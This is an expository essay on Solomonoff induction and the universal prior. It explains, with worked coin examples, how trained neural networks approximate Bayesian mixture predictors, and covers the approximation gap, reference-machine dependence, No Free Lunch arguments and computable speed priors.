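# Neural networks as approximations to an ideal Bayesian prior, and the gap that limited computation leaves

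## Priors, Bayesian prediction and the approximations behind a neural network

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of weights that a learner gives to possible explanations before it sees the data. Bayes' rule determines how those weights change as data arrive, but not which weights to start from. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose the starting weights, which gives some weight to every explanation that a computer program can express and more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can carry out this method exactly.

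Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, contain no explicitly written prior. Their developers set the network's parameters to random numbers, then adjust them until the network predicts a large body of data well. In many settings, the trained network still behaves much as a Bayesian learner with some prior would. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya, Wenliang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats such networks as approximations to Solomonoff's ideal. An example with a single coin is enough to explain the few concepts needed to assess how good the approximation is and the effects of its shortfall.

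### Bayes' rule on a coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands heads. Before the first toss, a learner gives "fair" a prior weight of 0.9 and "always heads" a weight of 0.1. Each possibility is a task, meaning a source of data described by the probabilities it assigns to what comes next. Other authors write "environment", "model" or "hypothesis" instead of "task". Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that these words all express the same concept in Bayesian learning.

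The coin now lands heads three times. A fair coin does this with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and a coin that always lands heads does it with probability 1. These two numbers are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by its likelihood, which gives 0.1125 for "fair" and 0.1 for "always heads". It then divides both products by their sum, 0.2125, so that they add up to one. The results, 0.53 for "fair" and 0.47 for "always heads", are the posterior weights.

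The learner can predict the fourth toss without deciding which coin it is holding. It averages the two coins' predictions using their current weights, which gives a probability of heads of 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 1 = 0.735. A predictor that averages in this way is called a mixture predictor, and it gives the exact Bayesian answer for its prior. Over a run of heads, its predictions change as follows:

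| Heads so far | Weight on "always heads" | Predicted chance of heads | Log loss if heads follows (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.591 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.654 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.735 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.01 |

A single tail would permanently reduce the weight on "always heads" to zero. If no tail appears, the prior makes a large difference early on. After the same three tosses, a learner that starts from equal weights predicts heads with probability 0.944, and one that starts with a weight of 0.001 on "always heads" predicts heads with probability 0.504. With enough data, the three learners' predictions converge, because none of them gave the true explanation a weight of zero.

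### Log loss, regret and the approximation gap

The last column of the table scores the predictions by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Using base 2 logarithms gives the loss in bits. A prediction of 0.735 for heads has a loss of 0.44 bits if heads comes up and 1.92 bits if tails does. A prediction made with full confidence has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong. Language models learn by minimising log loss over text, one fragment of a word at a time.

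Regret is the extra log loss a predictor suffers compared with a stated rival. Over three heads, a rival that was certain of heads from the start loses nothing, so the mixture predictor's regret is its whole loss, 0.86 + 0.76 + 0.61 = 2.23 bits. However long the run of heads continues, its regret stays below log2(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits, where 0.1 is the rival's prior weight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the general rule that, for any data, a mixture's regret against any task in it is at most log2(1/w), where w is the task's prior weight. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a sum that includes w times the rival's probability, so it cannot be lower than that term. Taking logarithms gives the bound. Against the fair coin, which has a weight of 0.9, the mixture's regret never exceeds about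 0.15 bits.

A neural network that approximates the exact calculation might, after three heads, give heads a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.735. Its log loss on the next toss would then be 0.071 bits higher than the mixture predictor's if the coin lands heads, and 0.181 bits lower if it lands tails. Weighted by the mixture's probabilities for the two outcomes, 0.735 and 0.265, the network's loss is about 0.004 bits higher on average. This average difference can never be negative, because no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the mixture when the mixture's weights are the true frequencies of the tasks.

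Summing these averages over a whole sequence gives the approximation gap, η. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) defines η as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture to the network, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. η equals the network's expected log loss minus the lowest expected log loss any predictor could reach. It weights each mistake by the probability of the situation in which the mistake occurs. Three opening heads have a probability of 0.2125 under the mixture, so a network that errs only at this point has a gap of roughly 0.0009 bits per sequence.

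An average of this kind can hide differences between coins. If the coin always lands heads, the network's prediction of 0.70 loses 0.071 bits more than the mixture's on the fourth toss. If the coin is fair, the network loses 0.055 bits less than the mixture. Li and Teng prove that when errors are averaged over tasks by prior weight, the network's excess loss over the true source is exactly the mixture's excess loss plus the gap. Genewein and colleagues write a similar sum for a single source, adding together the unavoidable randomness of the data, the regret of the ideal predictor and the approximation gap. That sum holds only loosely for one particular coin, since the network can do better than the mixture, as it does on the fair coin.

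### Short programs and the universal prior

In the coin example, the learner was given weights for two explanations. A learner in the wider world needs weights for everything that might be going on. Solomonoff proposed deriving them from each explanation's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A record of a million heads has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. Tasks have complexities too. Both coins in the example are simple, but a coin that lands tails on an arbitrary list of ten thousand occasions is complex because its program has to include the list.

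The universal prior gives a task with complexity K the weight

w = 2^(-K), up to a constant.

Each additional bit of program halves the weight, so a task that needs 30 bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a task that needs 20. The constant is needed partly because the weights 2^(-K) add up to less than one. Li and Teng correct for this by dividing by the total. Rathmanner and Hutter see the formula as combining two old maxims. Every computable task keeps some weight, which fits Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations, and the simplest task gets the most, which fits William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest theory.

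Solomonoff induction predicts with the mixture predictor built on this prior, and its total error on any computable source stays below a limit that grows with the source's K. The obstacle is computation, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for its output requires knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and no general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever print anything more.

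A learner with no preference among explanations learns nothing about what it has not yet seen. For example, a learner might give equal weight to every possible sequence of heads and tails. After a thousand heads in a row, it still predicts a 0.5 probability of heads, because half of the sequences consistent with those flips continue with heads and half with tails.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar example with functions. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and three of its values are known: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) that agree with these observations, and one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given value. A learner that started with equal weights on all functions therefore gives each possible answer for 0 a probability of 1/19, as it did before it saw any data, although most people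 would guess that 0 goes to 0. The No Free Lunch theorems generalize this result. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, included such a learner in their experiments on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. It chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fitted the data for half of the 128 possible input combinations, and it did no better than chance on the other half.

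### Two senses of a network's implicit prior

Neural networks generalise, so they must favour some explanations over others. A network predicts as if it had started from a particular prior, called its implicit prior, though nobody wrote that prior down. Researchers use the idea for two things.

In one sense, a network's prior is the bias that its untrained architecture and training method have toward some functions over others, before the network has seen any data. A network with random parameters already computes some function from inputs to outputs. Over many random draws of the parameters, some functions appear far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues define the prior of a function as the probability that a random draw of the parameters produces it. Training then adds its own bias, because many functions fit the same training data and the method has to arrive at one of them.

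The other sense concerns a pretrained network, which has already learned from sequences produced by many different tasks. Here the implicit prior is the weight that the network's predictions give to each task when it processes a new sequence. For example, a network might be trained on a million unlabeled sequences, 900,000 from fair coins and 100,000 from coins that always land heads. About 212,500 of the sequences open with three heads, and in about 156,250 of those, a share of 0.735, the fourth toss is also heads. A network that learns to predict the next toss as well as possible will therefore give heads a probability of 0.735 after three heads. Bayes' rule gives the same number, although nobody programmed the rule or the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 into the network.

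This is called amortised inference. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and afterwards a single pass through the network gives roughly the answer that Bayes' rule would give for any new data set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network approximates the map from inputs to outputs that Bayes' rule would define, rather than running the rule over a written-down prior each time someone uses it. From the outside, this looks like learning, because the network adapts to a new task from the examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. This is known as in-context learning.

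Researchers can try to recover the prior from a trained network. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the architecture that most language models use, on sequences of zeros and ones. Each sequence had its own probability of a one, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. They let the trained network generate long sequences from an empty input and recorded the fraction of ones in each. The fractions were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, closely matching the prior behind the training data. In the same test, a network trained on the two coins above should produce a sequence of all heads about one time in ten.

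The two senses are distinct because training can change the weights on tasks without changing the architecture's bias. For example, if the same untrained architecture is trained on equal numbers of fair and always-heads coins, it should output 0.944 after three heads. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) observes that a pretrained language model can have an entirely different set of biases from a network trained from scratch. But Ebtekar and colleagues hold that training data, however varied, do not determine what a network does on inputs it has not met, so good performance on those inputs must come partly from a bias present before training. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the architecture's bias to govern a network's behaviour outside the range of the training data.

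### The layers of approximation

In a 2020 argument about safety, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that a neural network rests on "a towering stack of imperfect approximations". One can divide the stack into five layers, starting from the ideal.

1. A computable stand-in replaces the ideal. Solomonoff induction draws on every program and on unlimited running time. Genewein and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers capped both the length of the programs and the number of steps they could run, and trained networks on the output. For a language model, text and code from the internet play a comparable part.
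2. The architecture brings its own bias over functions, which need not agree with the universal prior or with the stand-in.
3. The training method changes the parameters in small steps and may stop before it reaches the best ones. A network can output 0.70 even though parameters exist that would give 0.735.
4. The data are finite. In a training set of only twenty coin sequences, there is a 12 percent chance that not one comes from the always-heads coin, and the network then has no reason to give that coin any weight.
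5. The network is finite too. If it can take in only the last three tosses, it cannot distinguish a long unbroken run of heads from three heads after a tail. The mixture predictor's answer is close to 1 in the first case and exactly 0.5 in the second.

The approximation gap, η, reflects the five approximations in different ways. Li and Teng divide it into a representation error, because the family of networks may contain no exact copy of the mixture predictor, an optimisation error, and a term for the finite number of training sequences. Genewein and colleagues name the same three sources, which correspond to network size, training method and data. The stand-in changes the target, so a network could match a cut-down mixture perfectly, with η equal to zero, and still predict from a prior unlike Solomonoff's. The architecture's bias is harder to place. Aswadi and colleagues note that with enough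 capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation, the network is the Bayesian predictor for its training distribution. The architecture's initial bias then makes no difference on inputs that the distribution covers. Real training never meets those conditions, so the bias keeps some influence, but how much can't be determined from η alone.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that the gap between today's large models and Solomonoff induction is still large and will never close completely. They don't quantify it, because nobody can compute the exact Bayesian answer at that scale. This leaves open whether a network's prior can be called right, given that the choice of ideal is open to dispute and five layers of approximation lie between the ideal and the network. It also leaves open what it means to judge a network by a standard that no computer can meet.

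## Which prior would be the right one

Judging whether a network's prior is right requires an ideal prior to compare it with. The four main candidates are based on different definitions of "right".

| Ideal prior | Weight it gives to a task | Why it might count as right |
|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | The task's share of all the tasks the learner will meet | No other prior has a lower average log loss |
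| Universal prior | 2^(-K), where K is the task's complexity | Its total error stays limited on every computable source |
| Universal prior relative to existing information | The same, except that programs can look up anything the learner already has | No method within the learner's reach does much better |
| Endorsed prior | The weight a thoughtful person would settle on after reflection | It agrees with considered judgement |

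### The true frequencies

If tasks come from a known population, there is a strong case for using the population's own frequencies as the prior. In the coin example, a learner that starts from equal weights loses up to 0.53 bits more per sequence on average than one that starts from the true frequencies, regardless of sequence length.

Outside designed experiments, though, nobody knows the population, and there may not be one. A learner that predicts the world's weather, for example, sees only one history. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what should count as the true source when several seem plausible at the start. It could be a mixture of the plausible sources, the one that turns out to fit best, or a source that produces exactly the observed sequence with probability one. The last would have predicted everything perfectly, but no learner could have known to use it.

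Many Bayesian philosophers stop looking for a correct prior at this point. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes an "establishment view" that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires a person's degrees of belief to be coherent and to change by Bayes' rule, but it does not determine where they should start. A prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances. Solomonoff's universal prior is an attempt to overcome this limitation.

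### What Solomonoff's bound buys

The case for the universal prior rests mainly on a bound that Solomonoff published in 1978. Call the true source μ. At each step, take the difference between the universal mixture's probability for each outcome and μ's probability for it, square the differences and add them up. Then average over the sequences that μ produces. As Rathmanner and Hutter present the result, the total over all steps, without end, is at most

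K(μ) ln 2, up to a constant,

for every computable source μ.

The bound follows from the regret rule for mixtures. Since μ has a weight of 2^(-K(μ)), the regret against it is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. Averaged over sequences drawn from μ, the regret is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, one for each step. The squared error at each step is never larger than the divergence, so the squared errors add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 on average.

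If a source has a complexity of 100 bits, the predictor's expected total squared error is at most about 69. For a yes-or-no outcome, a probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to that total, 0.01 for each possible outcome. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore fewer than 3,500, even if the sequence never ends.

This is a strong guarantee for such a weak assumption. Each observation can depend on all earlier ones in any computable way, and the learner does not need to know the source or its complexity. Because the total error is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the source need not be computable. If some computable predictor does well on it, the universal mixture does almost as well.

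However, the bound limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. A source can behave simply for a million steps and then switch to something complicated. The bound can also be too large to be useful. For a source with a complexity of a billion bits, it is about 693 million.

Data the learner has already seen can greatly reduce the limit. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a source that repeats one detailed image with a complexity of about a million bits. The original bound allows errors on that scale. Once the learner has seen the image, a short instruction to copy it describes everything that follows, so a companion bound on future errors becomes very small.

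### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) shows how much can depend on this choice, using the example of a learner that sees a run of zeros and has to predict what comes next. In an ordinary programming language, "always print zero" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", but in a language with different basic operations it can be longer. Neth calls a machine that uses the second kind of language "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise.

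Suppose the all-zeros rule takes 10 bits on the ordinary machine and the switching rule takes 30. The all-zeros rule then gets 2^20 times as much weight, or about a million times. Both rules fit ten zeros perfectly, so the data do not change this ratio. If these are the only two rules, the learner favors another zero by about a million to one. On a gruesome machine that swaps the two lengths, it favors a one by the same odds.

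Rathmanner and Hutter nevertheless call the universal prior "completely objective". Its defenders rely on the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it is given a translator, so changing the machine changes K by at most the translator's length. In the example, a 20-bit translator would be enough. Neth also describes a result that priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. However, he shows that this can fail for the computable approximations a real learner would have to use.

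The weakness of this defence is that translators can be arbitrarily long. Sterkenburg notes that if we fix two machines in advance and let a sequence grow, their measures of its complexity per symbol converge. But if we fix the sequence first, the choice of machine can change its complexity by any amount and its probability by any ratio. Learners in practice are in the second situation, since they must predict from a finite amount of data.

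A small constant can also do a lot of harm. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts with a universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" around an arbitrary policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions). Half of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once it deviates. A weight of ε/2 goes to an ordinary universal mixture. As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other.

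With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from any deviation, so it keeps following the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. Leike and Hutter point out that such an agent could be stuck with a policy that predicts only a third of a sequence's bits correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The dogmatic prior does little harm when it is used only for prediction, because its regret against the ordinary mixture is at most log2(2/0.01), or about 7.6 bits. The damage comes when an agent acts on it, because the agent never makes the observations that would correct the prior. A milder problem affects prediction too. If the chosen machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, Solomonoff's bound cannot guarantee fewer than m errors.

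One remedy would be to find a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried this in 2010. He imagined universal machines simulating one another, with a simulation being more likely if it needed a shorter translator. He looked for a stable distribution over machines and found that none exists. One could instead require short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

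### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg also questions whether the preference for short programs is what makes the universal prior succeed. Its predictions converge on every computable source as long as each source has some weight. If the sources were listed in any order and given weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the mixture would still converge. He cites a theorem that defining universal predictors by program length gives the same family as taking all computable choices of weights over a suitably broad class of sources. Short programs are therefore one way to describe these predictors, but they don't explain why the predictors succeed.

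A partial reply is that the weights must add up to no more than one, so only finitely many tasks can have a weight above any given level, and very complex tasks must on the whole get very little. This still leaves open the order of the first billion tasks, where the ordinary and gruesome machines disagree. Rathmanner and Hutter give a stronger reply, that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are either weaker or the same up to a constant, but that constant also depends on the machine.

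Ebtekar and colleagues list two more critics of using the universal prior as a gold standard. In a 2014 paper, Simon McGregor discusses natural descriptions and anthropic bias, the effect that an observer's own existence has on what it can observe. In a 2020 paper, Daniel Herrmann disputes a learning-theory argument for Occam's razor.

### No Free Lunch and the appeal to experience

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simplicity" can describe almost any preference, and they build their own defence of universal induction without relying on it. They start from the earlier example of a function known only to send 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but the cubic

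x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 19, fits the same three points and gives 9 at zero.

The advice from learning theory is to choose from a small family of functions, because a large family can fit a few points by accident. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this arithmetic, and only 361 of the form ax + b, which seems to favour f(x) = x. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the polynomials that begin with x³ − 4x². This family looks contrived, and it was in fact chosen to fit the data, but Ebtekar and colleagues ask what, other than intuition, makes it more contrived than the straight lines. A learner that chooses from the straight lines does well if the truth is f(x) = x and badly if it is the cubic, and the reverse holds for a learner that chooses from the other family.

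The natural reason to favour simple rules is that they have worked before. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) support this with theory and experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They argue that No Free Lunch theorems assume all data sets are equally likely, and that almost all of these are incompressible noise. They prove that on randomly labelled data, a classifier with a short description almost certainly cannot do much better than chance. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier that fits into 10,000 bits must have a loss of at least about 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

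Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections, and of most of the real tables they tried, to well below the size random labels would need. They also turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure these networks are designed for. A mathematical bound based on how far the networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

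Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the sequence's shortest formula. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced repetitive strings of zeros and ones more often than irregular ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data and neural networks share a bias toward low complexity, and that No Free Lunch theorems should not influence how people build models.

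Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute this evidence, but they ask what the complexity is relative to. They also object to using past success as the ultimate justification for a bias, because expecting a bias to keep working is itself an inference from seen to unseen cases, and No Free Lunch applies to it too. Suppose a learner has met a thousand problems whose answers are functions from the 19 numbers to themselves, and every answer was a straight line. There are 19^19 such functions (about 2 × 10^24). If we number them, the list of answers is itself a single function, from a problem's number to its answer's number. The earlier count applies to this larger function as well. Among all the ways the list could continue, each possible answer comes next equally often, so a learner with no initial bias about such lists learns nothing from its thousand successes.

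Evolution doesn't remove the need for a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute one fixed function. The inputs on three successive days are 4, 8 and 11, and only creatures that return the input survive. If the original population contained all functions equally, one nineteenth of the survivors will pass the test on the fourth day, the chance rate. Selection has the same effect here as Bayes' rule, with the original population as the prior. In nature, the starting population was not uniform, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

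The two papers address different questions. The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues help explain why networks have done well on the data people have given them so far. They can't show that future data will be similar without already assuming that it will be.

### The information vantage point

Since experience cannot supply the first bias, Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring accessible predictors, meaning ones the learner could obtain. They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but someone with internet access can retrieve it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title.

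They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a learner already has. Formally, it is a reference machine together with a store of data, q, which programs can consult. For a person at a computer, q might contain the computer's files and a copy of the web. The universal prior relative to q still gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program can now use anything in q by pointing to it. A method that takes millions of bits to write from scratch may take only a few hundred to fetch. The prior also depends less on the choice of reference machine. If the learner has access to a better programming language, q contains an interpreter for it, so using that language lengthens a program only by a pointer.

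Their Theorem 3 compares M^q, the mixture predictor for this prior, with any rival whose code is p. For every data sequence x,

regret of M^q against the rival ≤ MI^q(p : x), up to a constant.

The constant depends only on the reference machine. The term MI^q(p : x) is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data. It equals how much lower the mixture's log loss on x would be if it had access to p as well as q.

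The theorem follows from comparing the rival and M^q with a mixture that has access to both p and q. This mixture's loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant, because "run the code in p" is a short program. The difference in loss between M^q and the mixture is, by definition, the mutual information. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a large margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks.

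For example, a rival's code might contain next season's results for 1,000 evenly matched games. This rival can beat M^q by about 1,000 bits, and it has about 1,000 bits of information that M^q lacks. Another rival's code might contain a million random digits unrelated to the data. An older bound, based on the rival's complexity, would allow it to win by a million bits, but Theorem 3 allows almost no advantage from those digits.

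A second theorem limits how much extra information about the data a rival's code can contain on average. If a procedure of r bits, with access to q and to random numbers, writes the code, the limit is r bits, up to a constant. A programmer with the same information as the learner therefore has no short recipe for producing a much better predictor.

### Right, or only hard to beat

Theorem 3 shows that M^q is hard to beat, but as Ebtekar and colleagues say, the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because it assumes nothing about the data. If the data follow a pattern that nobody in the learner's position could have found, M^q and every accessible rival will predict badly. A prior equal to the true frequencies would do better, but the learner has no way to obtain it.

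Two priors can also both be hard to beat and still make opposite predictions. In the example of the zeros, the ordinary and gruesome machines differ by only about 20 bits, which a bound "up to a constant" ignores. But after ten zeros, one predictor assigns nearly all its probability to another zero, while the other assigns nearly all of it to a one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on a common reference machine, chosen to keep the constants small. This would rule out the gruesome machine in practice, but the reason for choosing one machine over the other would have to come from outside the theorem.

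Even with a fixed machine and the same information, the prediction depends on how the learner uses what it knows. Suppose it has seen a long run of zeros. If it treats the run as the beginning of the sequence it is predicting, the probability it assigns to a one coming next tends to zero as the run gets longer. If it puts the run into q and starts a new sequence, that probability never falls below some fixed positive level. In the second case the theorem measures regret on the new sequence alone, so the predictor must also stay close to rivals such as "always one". Ebtekar and colleagues recommend the first approach for minimising total loss over a lifetime and the second for limiting regret in each separate episode. They don't claim that either gives the true probability of a one.

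The guarantee also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor assign some probability to each outcome. If the learner must instead predict a single outcome at each step and is scored by its number of mistakes, there are sequences on which M^q is wrong every time. On any such sequence, one of two very simple rules, "always zero" or "always one", is right at least half the time.

Theorem 3 does justify the claim that a learner with unlimited computation is not to blame for predicting with M^q, because it will not lose many bits to a rival that it could have used instead. This may be the most that a general theorem can offer a learner that cannot know the true frequencies.

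### The prior one would endorse

Most people would immediately reject the gruesome machine and the dogmatic prior, although both satisfy the formal definition of universality. The fourth ideal, the endorsed prior, takes such judgements as the standard. It consists of the weights a thoughtful person would accept after considering the arguments and consequences. It can reflect things that program length leaves out, such as whether an explanation of the world allows for observers. Some AI safety researchers treat this prior as a design goal.

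Its main disadvantage is that nobody has written it down. Thoughtful people may also disagree, and the establishment view that Sterkenburg describes gives no way to tell which of two coherent people is mistaken. The argument about experience also applies to reflection, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from evolution, education and past success, and so depends on a starting bias that none of these can justify.

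In the coin example, the ideals would mostly agree if the learner had reliable records of a million earlier coins, of which 900,000 were fair. The true frequencies would be 0.9 and 0.1, and a person who trusts the records would endorse the same weights. A short program can count the coins in the records, so the universal prior given the records would predict almost as well as those weights. Without the records, the universal prior gives weight to both coins because both are simple, but the ratio depends on the reference machine. When a question has no such records, the true frequencies are unknown or undefined, and the choice among the other ideals can change the answer.

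## What is lost when the ideal is made computable

The main defect of the universal prior is that no program can compute its predictions, whichever reference machine is chosen. Any method that runs on a real computer, including a neural network, is therefore a substitute, and each substitute favours some explanations that the ideal does not.

### Why no program can compute the prediction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol from two totals, the weight of all programs whose output continues the data with a 0 and the weight of all those that continue it with a 1. A computer can approach these totals from below by running all programs side by side and adding each program's weight once its output matches.

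Suppose that after a day, the programs found so far that print 0 next have a total weight of 2^(-30), and those that print 1 next have a total weight of 2^(-40). The estimate then favours 0 by about a thousand to one. But a 20-bit program that has reproduced the data and is still running may print a 1 tomorrow. That would add 2^(-20) to the total for 1 and shift the odds to about a thousand to one in its favour. Ruling this out requires knowing whether the program will ever print another symbol. This is a form of the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

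Sterkenburg calls the ideal's predictions "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce estimates that converge to the right probability. But the estimates need not improve at every step, and there is no way to tell how far they are from that probability. A learner has to stop at some point and use the current estimate. If its stopping rule is computable, the procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and no such predictor can keep the ideal's guarantee.

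### Putnam's diagonal argument

In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning, Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor of zeros and ones fails on some computable sequence. Each symbol in that sequence is the one to which the predictor, run on the symbols before it, gives the lower probability, or a 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The predictor therefore never gives the correct symbol a probability above 0.5, and it loses at least one bit per symbol forever. The sequence is computable because a program can print it using only the predictor's code and a few extra lines.

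For example, a learner might assume that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, its mixture predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The first prediction is 0.5, so the construction picks tails. Heads now has a probability of 1/3, so the construction picks heads. The prediction returns to 0.5, so the next pick is tails again. The resulting sequence alternates between tails and heads, and an exact Bayesian calculation never does better than guessing on it.

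A wider prior could include alternating sequences, but the construction would then produce a different sequence on which the wider prior fails. As Sterkenburg presents it, the argument applies to every predictor that eventually succeeds on all computable sequences, so a mixture of all computable sources would be uncomputable with any positive weights, not just those that favor short programs. He also shows that weaker notions of computability do not avoid the problem, because a version of the argument applies to each of them.

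How soon this matters depends on the complexity of the sequence. If a network has ten billion 16-bit parameters, a program that contains it is about 160 billion bits long. The ideal's regret on the network's diagonal sequence could in principle be that large, so the ideal is sure to be ahead only after about 160 billion symbols. A shorter description of the network, such as its training code and a pointer to its data, would reduce that number. The ideal would learn the alternating sequence quickly because a very short program generates it.

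The diagonal sequence also takes longer to compute than the predictor's own answers, because producing each symbol involves running the predictor. One could therefore seek guarantees only for sequences that can be computed quickly, and accept that the learner may fail on slower ones.

### Limits on length and time

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, point to three infinities in the ideal: there are infinitely many programs, programs can run for ever, and outputs can be endless. Their computable prior admits only programs of at most L bits, stops each after s steps, and stops the output at n symbols. For a sequence x of at most n symbols,

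M_{s,L,n}(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over admitted programs p whose output begins with x.

As the three limits grow, this sum rises to the universal prior's value. Drawing samples is easy, because it only requires feeding random bits to the machine and stopping it at the limits, so the limited prior is useful for producing training data. Calculating the sum by running every program is much harder, since there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs for L = 100.

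The limits are abrupt, so a program that needs s steps keeps its full weight while one that needs s + 1 gets none. Most long sequences also get zero probability. With L = 100, the admitted programs can print at most about 2^101 different outputs, but there are 2^256 sequences of 256 bits. If one of the sequences they can't print occurs, the log loss is infinite. The ideal prior avoids this because every finite sequence has a program that contains it and prints it.

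Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, replaces the sharp time limit with a gradual penalty. It is based on a procedure that runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length ℓ up to i gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs get more time, and output that first appears in a later phase gets less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to giving a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps a weight of 2^(-2ℓ)/t. They propose a variant with the weight 2^(-ℓ)/t, in which doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit.

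The priors can disagree about which of two explanations to favour. Suppose a 20-bit program takes 2^30 steps to print the data, and a 40-bit program takes 2^8 steps.

| Prior | Weight of short, slow program | Weight of long, fast program | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(-20) | 2^(-40) | Short, by about a million to one |
| Cut-off prior with L = 50 and s = 2^20 | 0 | 2^(-40) | Long, with no chance of revision |
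| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^(-70) | 2^(-88) | Short, by about 260,000 to one |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2^(-50) | 2^(-48) | Long, by four to one |

Schmidhuber's prior penalises length twice as heavily as the variant does, so in this case it is closer to the ideal. In the variant, sequences that take more than t steps to compute have a total weight of at most 1/t. A learner with this prior starts by assuming that the world takes few steps to compute, but evidence can overcome the assumption, because a billion steps add a penalty of only about 30 bits.

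The penalty grows with the amount of data, since printing more symbols takes more steps. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. The ideal loses at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence is. The variant loses at most 100 + 2 log2(n) bits, which is about 140 bits for a million symbols and 160 for a billion.

Filan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers every source whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The loss can be any score between 0 and 1 per symbol, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. If a predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of L over n symbols (a different L from the length limit above), the variant's expected loss exceeds it by at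 most

2D + 2√(LD),

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. On a sequence without randomness, L is zero, so the number of wrong guesses grows at most logarithmically.

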